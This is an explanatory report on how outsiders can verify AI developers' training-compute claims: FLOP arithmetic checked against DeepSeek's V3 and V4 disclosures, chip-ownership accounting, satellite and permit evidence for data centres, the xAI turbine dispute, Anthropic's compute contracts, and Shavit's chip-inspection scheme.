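The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. The parameters that a token skips add almost nothing to the computation.

The other estimate multiplies chips, time and speed, as in the earlier example of 10,000 imaginary chips, and then corrects for the fact that real chips fall short of their top speed:

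training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed, as listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind a large public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. An earlier guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models.

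A verifier who has all the figures can put the first estimate into the second formula and solve for utilisation. An answer between 30% and 50% makes the declaration plausible. An answer of 90% would suggest that the developer left out some chips or hours, and an answer of 3% would suggest that the chips were mostly doing something else.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published all the necessary figures when it released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek said this took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The first formula gives

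6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An H800 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the declared hours would have produced

2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Utilisation was therefore about 33%, which is realistic. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation, rather than only those active for each token, would get an impossible 600% and might accuse DeepSeek of hiding most of its chips.

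The result also depends on the number format. The H800's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, and using the 8-bit peak lowers the calculated utilisation to about 17%. *How DeepSeek Did It* explains that V3's training mixed 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit and 32-bit, so neither peak fits exactly. A verifier who gets 17% should check the format before suspecting the stated compute figure.

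*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) reports measurements by DeepSeek's own engineers. They give a utilisation of 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how they count attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others. The 44% figure includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model ignores.

Both of Zhao and colleagues' utilisation figures are above the 33% estimate, for two reasons. The six-operations rule leaves out attention, so it gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion. The 33% estimate also includes 124,000 declared hours that went into later stages, such as teaching the model to handle longer texts. Using 250 billion operations per token and only the 2.664 million hours of the main run gives a utilisation of 39%, the same as their lower figure.

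That is reassuring, but all these numbers come from DeepSeek. The hours also look calculated rather than read from a log. DeepSeek said that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and for 14.8 trillion tokens that gives exactly 2.664 million. A figure calculated this way would leave out any time lost to crashes and restarts.

### What the check would catch

If DeepSeek had declared 1 million hours for the same model and data, the implied utilisation would have been 92%, which is implausibly high. At 50% utilisation or less, the run needs at least 1.85 million hours. A developer that used 2.788 million hours could therefore have hidden about a third of them without the figures looking odd, or somewhat more given the 8-bit arithmetic.

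DeepSeek could have hidden much more compute by also understating the number of tokens. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published the weights, but the training data is not public. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens, then halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, would pass the check.

The arithmetic can't identify the chips either. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that H800s compute as fast as H100s and differ in the speed of the links between chips. The same calculation would therefore still work if DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s, which US rules barred from China. A newer chip would change the calculation a lot. NVIDIA reports training the V3 model at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each of its GB300 chips, about four times what DeepSeek got from an H800. A declaration in chip-hours therefore means little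 without the chip model.

### The $5.6 million

The best-known number about V3 is its cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying its 2.788 million hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Nobody was billed this amount, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, as Patel and colleagues point out. At $3 per hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. A verifier therefore can't learn anything about compute from the dollar figure beyond the number of hours.

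DeepSeek said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of creating the model. Patel and colleagues compare this to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. They note that one of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way to reduce the memory a model needs, took a team several months to develop. Salaries also add substantially to the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research staff made up 22–33% of development costs for the models it examined, excluding equity.

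The two formulas miss the experiments and failed runs that headline figures tend to omit, as well as the generation of training data and any chips busy with other work. The missing compute could be very large. A company with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's declared run would use 0.6% of them. Such a company could truthfully publish the same figures as DeepSeek.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

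In January 2025, Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Hopper also includes the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and they objected that other people had misreported their estimate as 50,000 H100s. They put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion.

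The estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, so outsiders can't easily check it. Some of the supporting evidence is more concrete. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021, before the export restrictions. DeepSeek also claimed in job advertisements to have access to tens of thousands of chips. It may have exaggerated to attract staff, but the claim is its own and implies far more than 2,048 chips.

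Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the network they designed for V3 could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that they deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". That figure covers one cluster. Patel and colleagues describe chips in several places that DeepSeek shares with the hedge fund High-Flyer and that are also used for trading, research and inference. Both accounts can be true, and the total depends on whether High-Flyer's chips count as DeepSeek's.

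In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, without stating how much compute it had used. Patel and colleagues also drew a conclusion from this omission, arguing that a figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek's public account suggested, because generating R1's training data took so much computing.

The first formula offers a rough test of the part about data. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek's final dataset had 800,000 samples. Suppose each was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek threw away 99 for every one it kept. Generating them all would take

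2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 8 × 10^5 × 10^4 × 100 ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 2% of V3's training. The reinforcement learning comes on top of that, but the data alone would not have required a huge undisclosed cluster. In September 2025 DeepSeek put R1's additional training at 147,000 H800 hours, about 5% of V3's. This figure, too, is DeepSeek's own and covers only the successful runs.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

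DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the figure for V3. A verifier has nothing to compare this estimate with, because the abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), unlike V3's, does not state the chip-hours.

The argument has since shifted from the number of chips to their type and location. US rules bar the export of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to China. In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, and Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched"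 and that it had seen no evidence of it.

Technical evidence followed on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which describes a way to identify hardware from published weights. Training starts from random numbers, and the chip that generates them affects their pattern. Traces of that pattern survive in the finished model, so the researchers searched for the chip and settings that would reproduce them. V3 matched Hopper, while both versions of V4 matched Blackwell. The method also correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had named it.

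This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to some Blackwell chips. The best match for each of the six models was at least 49 standard deviations from chance, and the researchers expected chance alone to reach about 8. But the fingerprint comes from the chip that created the model's starting values, which is probably the same type that trained it. For V3, the fingerprint can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so, like the arithmetic, it doesn't show which was used.

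Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of V4-Pro's cluster, using the first formula and an assumed utilisation of 35%. Its best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. As a test, the researchers applied the same method to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match gives only limited support to the V4-Pro estimate, because DeepSeek had said how long V3's run took and 35% is close to V3's actual utilisation, while both figures are guesses for V4-Pro.

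None of this establishes that DeepSeek broke the law. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, explains that the controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it. A customer in Shenzhen can log in to chips in Malaysia. In the summer of 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation against another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, saying it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

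In September 2026 the US cyber defence agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of copying the abilities of American models through "industrial-scale knowledge distillation campaigns", which means training their own models on the American models' output (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026). If this is true, some of the computing behind the accused companies' models ran on American companies' chips, and a count of DeepSeek's own hardware would not include it.

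So V3's declared figures have held up, but they were never about DeepSeek's total. For that, outsiders still depend on estimates like SemiAnalysis's.

### When the developer publishes nothing

Many developers disclose neither a model's size nor the chips used to train it. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models with known training compute against that compute, fits a curve, and finds the compute at which the curve matches the score of the model in question. It then combines the estimates from many benchmarks with whatever else it knows about the developer's hardware.

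The method assumes that the model being checked uses compute about as efficiently as the models on the curve. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. A comparison with models from a year earlier could therefore overestimate compute by a factor of four. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing only similarly efficient models, but it can't do this when the model's efficiency is in dispute. DeepSeek claimed to have matched leading models with much less compute. An investigator using benchmark scores to test that claim would mistake any real gain in efficiency for hidden chips.

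Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Margin | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

A model gets the first label if its developer reports everything except possibly utilisation. OpenAI's GPT-4 gets the last label, because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. The top of the range for that label is almost a thousand times the bottom. An estimate that wide is useful for studying trends across hundreds of models, but it can't show that a developer understated its compute by half, or reliably place a model above or below a legal threshold.

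### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

The six-operations rule suits models that learn almost entirely from a fixed body of text. V3 fits because the final stage after its main run took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU hours. The rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because developers seldom disclose how many tokens the model generated in those attempts.

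Even with that number, the two formulas may disagree. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. But chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. Suppose utilisation is 4% for generation and 40% for training. Generation would then account for a quarter of the operations but 77% of the chip time. A verifier who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the compute by a factor of more than three, even though the developer had reported its chips and hours honestly.

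For V4, DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP calculated above does not include the compute for any of these steps.

Parameter count is also a weaker guide to compute for long texts, because attention accounts for more of the computation. V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, V3.2, so by the rule it should use more compute per token. But DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses only 27% as much compute per token as V3.2, because its form of attention needs less computation.

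Heavy inference also makes the benchmark method less reliable. DeepSeek offers V4-Pro with different amounts of reasoning, and the smaller V4-Flash gets similar results to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it can reason for longer. Epoch AI's curves would therefore give a higher training compute estimate for the same weights if the model reasoned for longer during the test.

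## Looking for undisclosed compute in public evidence

A developer can leave a cluster out of every figure it publishes, but it still has to get the chips from somebody, put them in a building, power and cool them, and pay the bills. Outsiders can look for traces of each step. A sensible order is:

1. Chips. An investigator compares the number of AI chips sold with the number that known owners have. The difference limits how large a secretly owned cluster could be, but it gives no location.
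2. Buildings and power. Satellite images, permits and grid connections can locate a site and suggest its size. They rarely identify the company using it.
3. Contracts. Securities filings, court records, leaks and employees can connect a developer to a site or a supplier. They seldom give a reliable number of chips.

Someone with a tip about a particular building can start with the second step, but the chip count still helps them judge whether the tip is possible.

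### Counting chips

Chip accounting is feasible because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026). *How to Catch a GPU*, their paper on enforcing international agreements that would limit AI development, divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared sites. They conclude that the search for undeclared sites would fail first if dangerous AI came to need less compute.

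Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips". They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but they give no calculation for it, so it is a rough guess.

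The unit is also wrong, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' combined peak speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) confirms that the 20.2 million is in this unit, since it gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. The missing million could therefore be about 430,000 TPUv7s or a much larger number of old chips.

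A limit of a million H100-equivalents on hidden clusters is very loose. If a single owner had all the missing chips, it would allow for a secret cluster almost as large as the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million.

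Estimation error alone could account for the missing million. Nobody publishes a ledger of who bought which chip. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip companies report. Nvidia also discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. This leaves wide margins:

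- Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's own TPU chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. It is wider than the whole missing million.
- Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it bought 224,000, and Meta never confirmed a number.

The figures also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so another year of sales could change the totals considerably.

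Most of the 3.36 million chips with "other" owners are probably not secret. Epoch AI says these owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. However, the figure for China given above leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Records may still list the first buyers as the owners of these chips.

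The most important limitation is that the count is of chips by owner, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If OpenAI secretly rented 200,000 chips from Microsoft, those chips would be among the 15.7 million with a known owner, so the limit of a million would not apply to them. Since July 2026, Epoch AI has published separate estimates of the compute that leading developers use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

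### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI has the best public method for finding data centres. Its researchers collect leads from news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases, then search satellite images of the places mentioned. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

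From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells the two apart by looking for three features together: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when a company clears land and puts up a building, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

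Images can also indicate whether a building is in use. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged one of the Horinger buildings operational partly because some of its cooling fans had coloured smears on them. A satellite can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear in the image.

Permits can provide details that images can't show. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list their number and capacity, the address, the owner and any planned buildings. Many local governments put these documents online. But a permit describes a plan, which the company may later shrink, expand or delay, and the generators don't always back up the whole site.

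By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had put the figure at 15%. About half of all capacity is missing from the database, including many sites below 100 MW, so a site's absence is very weak evidence that anyone is hiding it.

Other researchers can repeat only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells a similar model privately.

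### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an observer could expect to see at different sizes, assuming the operator makes no effort to hide the site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
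| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has much more cooling than most buildings its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is harder to spot because its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's.

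They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that this rests on a single test of an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

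AI clusters are hard to identify from electricity records because they draw a high, steady load day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. An operator can also generate its own power, in which case the utility's records omit most of the load.

### From megawatts to chips

An investigator who has found a site can estimate its power from its cooling. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

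The next step is to separate the power for the computers, known as IT power, from the power for cooling, lighting and losses. At peak, Epoch AI assumes that a whole site draws 1.2 times its IT power if a hyperscaler runs it and 1.4 times otherwise. The number of chips is then

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including the rest of the equipment.

Colossus 1, the first of the data centres that xAI built in Memphis, is a useful test because both figures are public. Aesop Academy (2026) gives about 300 MW and an estimated 220,000 chips. Suppose they are all H100s. Nvidia's server for eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 1.45 kW. If the 300 MW is all IT power, the site can run

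300,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 207,000 chips.

That is 6% below the reported number. If the 300 MW includes cooling, the IT power is 214 MW and the estimate falls to 148,000 chips. Someone who missed this difference might accuse the company of exaggerating its chip count by half, or look for a power source that doesn't exist.

Estimating power from images adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI finds that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 1, that error alone would give a range of 148,000 to 290,000 chips, so an operator could understate a cluster of this size by 50,000 chips without contradicting the images.

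Estimating compute from power also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 476 per megawatt, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power. An investigator who assumed that Horinger used Google's chips would overestimate its compute by about 75%.

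Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause large errors in power estimates. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and its model estimated 1.5 GW for one building. Epoch AI noticed the mistake only because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, so a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX, announced Colossus 1 in June 2024. The site was never secret, but outsiders had to work out how xAI was powering it.

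xAI's site had an 8 MW grid connection when it opened, according to Data Center Dynamics, enough for about 5,500 H100s. Residents noticed gas turbines there, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that represents local opponents of the project, asked the county health department for the permits. The department had none. In August 2024 the group wrote to the department that xAI had installed nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW (*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits*, 2024). That would power up to about 69,000 more H100s, before allowing for cooling. An investigator with only the utility's figures would have underestimated the site's power supply by a factor of more than ten.

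In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs that the Southern Environmental Law Center published on 9 April showed 35. Days later, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't settle this, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one, so the law center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. The new images showed more than 30 turbines running, according to the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, and Willison cites a count of 33 from The Guardian.

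The law center opposes xAI in court, so its account of the law is partisan. The images are much better evidence because anyone can count the hot spots, and it is hard to explain a turbine that hot unless it was running. They show only which turbines were running during the flight, about two weeks after the mayor spoke.

xAI's replies concerned the permits and not the number of turbines. Its consultant said that temporary units could stay for up to 364 days without one. In June the company said the units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", according to Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the center, answered that turbines had no such exemption and that the 364 days were over anyway.

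On 2 July the health department granted the permit for 15 turbines. It said that xAI had met all applicable environmental regulations, the Tri-State Defender reported. Thermal images from the day before showed 24 turbines on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. According to the law center, xAI later removed the turbines that lacked permits, and in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits.

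The same thing then happened at a larger scale. In late 2025 xAI brought 27 turbines with nearly 500 MW of capacity to Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2 across the state line, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Reporters flew a thermal drone over them. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, and on 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources", but did not decide whether the company had broken the Clean Air Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

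Running turbines are good evidence that a site is using far more power than its grid connection supplies. They can't show what the chips are doing or which company is using them, and by June 2026 another company had access to Colossus 1.

### Following one contract

That company was Anthropic. More details of the deal came out as each company prepared to go public and had to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

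The two companies announced the deal on 6 May 2026 without giving a price. SpaceX's S-1 followed on 20 May. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes from it, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion per month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider.

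The price also helps to check the size of the deal. If it covered only the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 chips × 730 hours) ≈ $7.80 per chip-hour.

That is far above the $2 or $3 an hour that people used to estimate DeepSeek's costs. Either Anthropic was paying a very high price for short-notice compute, or the deal covered more than those 220,000 chips. SpaceX's S-1 partly supports the second explanation, because it describes capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. But it doesn't give the number of chips, so an outsider can't tell how much of the difference this explains.

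SpaceX did not publish the contracts. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked whether it had considered filing them, and SpaceX justified leaving them out by citing the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October, gave different terms. It listed two agreements that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, two and a half times the May figure. Neither side could give notice under the first agreement before January 2027, or under the second before March. Cape Fear Advisors explain that the companies had amended the deal since SpaceX last described it by name. Both filings could therefore have been correct when filed. By October, an investigator who read only SpaceX's filing would have badly underestimated the deal.

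The October filing also covers compute that Anthropic doesn't have yet. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. The amended filing of 2 November puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a further $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or falls under contracts that can still be terminated. A chip count estimated from these sums would therefore describe a huge cluster, much of which has not been built.

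Securities filings are among the best public evidence of a compute arrangement because a company can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads investors. But they include only what lawyers decide investors need to know. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of SpaceX's S-1 said the first two Colossus II clusters had cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, and that the public version omitted this. An investigator who divided SpaceX's construction spending by the benchmark would have underestimated those clusters' power by a factor of about four. Private companies such as DeepSeek file nothing comparable.

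### Leaks, lawsuits and employees

Leaked documents can be accurate and still not match what a company later publishes. Figures from a draft of Anthropic's S-1 leaked on 20 October, six days before the public filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. The Amazon figure matches the amended filing, but the Google and Microsoft figures are lower than the filing's by $10 billion and $14 billion, perhaps because Anthropic signed or enlarged contracts in the meantime. The headline figure of $750 billion was a much less reliable measure of compute, since it included up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation.

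Lawsuits can reveal facts that a company would otherwise keep private. When xAI asked an appeals court to pause the turbine case, it argued that the US military relies on its chatbot Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny. Statements about what a site's computing is used for are rare, but xAI had a reason to stress the site's importance, so the claim needs support from other sources.

Employees may know what the other sources leave out, including the number of chips and the name of the customer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways of verifying an agreement, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They like that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how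 many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

If each person who knows about a hidden cluster has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 do. But employees don't decide independently, because they watch what happens to the first person who speaks up. If the company punishes that person, others may stay silent, and the true chance could be much lower.

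### Can a large cluster stay hidden?

Epoch AI considers large data centres discoverable because the massive chillers that cool their chips are hard to hide. Evidence from open societies supports this, as Colossus 1 attracted photographers, lawyers and reporters within months. Epoch AI could also measure Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images without inside help.

However, nobody was trying hard to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips and has no obvious cooling fans outside, so a large site could look unremarkable. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

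An operator could also divide the cluster. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would need about 5 MW apiece, below the level at which satellites are known to work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for this reason that verifiers should track chips and not rely on detecting secret data centres. Advances in distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, let scattered sites act as a single large one. The sites could be anywhere, while the chips all come from a few factories. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none left, and later chips could report their own location. (Scher and Thiergart would still monitor buildings as well.)

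An operator who scatters chips across twenty sites needs twenty power supplies, more staff and good connections between the sites, so more people would know the secret. Tracking works much better for new chips than for those already sold. If every chip had a verified location from the factory onwards, the disappearance of 100,000 would leave a gap in the records, whereas today it could go unnoticed among the million already unaccounted for.

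Searching for chips already in use and tracking new ones work best together. Records of existing chips are poor, so finding them depends on evidence from images, power use and people. Tracking could keep the number of undisclosed chips from growing, but chip makers and governments would have to cooperate in ways they don't yet.

Neither approach helps much in finding out who rents a cluster. A rented cluster can have a known owner, a permit, and a page in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site even after a perfect analysis, because the arrangements between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret. Its entry for the Omaha site lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. A developer that wanted to hide compute might therefore do best to rent it from a large cloud company under a confidential contract. An investigator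 would then need the contract, the bills, or somebody who had seen them.

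## Measuring what a known data centre is running

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 50,000 AI chips and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions. Inspectors who visit and find the chips there still don't know whether some of them are also training an undisclosed model, because the same hardware can do both.

Measuring what a known data centre is running, like searching for unknown sites, is a way to check whether a developer's disclosure is complete. It is easier because the verifier knows where to put the instruments. The verifier can examine the chips, the power they draw, or the data entering and leaving the building.

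### Shavit's proposal

Much of the later work builds on a plan by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The plan works like this:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also stores a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it.
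2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and some intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer then has to show which training run produced each one.
4. Countries that make chips keep track of who owns them, so that inspectors have a full list to choose from.

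Because the weights at any moment depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a different, innocent run that ends in the same weights. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, but most ways of doing so leave damage that inspectors can look for.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose the run uses a share q of the owner's chips. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, a chip from the run has about a 95% chance of holding at least one copy from the past month. To have a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors must examine n chips a year, where

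(1 − 0.95q)^n = 0.1, so n ≈ 2.3 ÷ 0.95q

A run of 10^25 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would occupy some 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, q is 0.314% and inspectors need to examine about 770 chips a year. A run the size of GPT-3 needs only ten chips for a year, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections. The method is therefore practical for frontier models and hopeless for small ones. (Strictly, the guarantee covers runs of twice the stated size, because weights from the first half could have come from a smaller, permitted run.)

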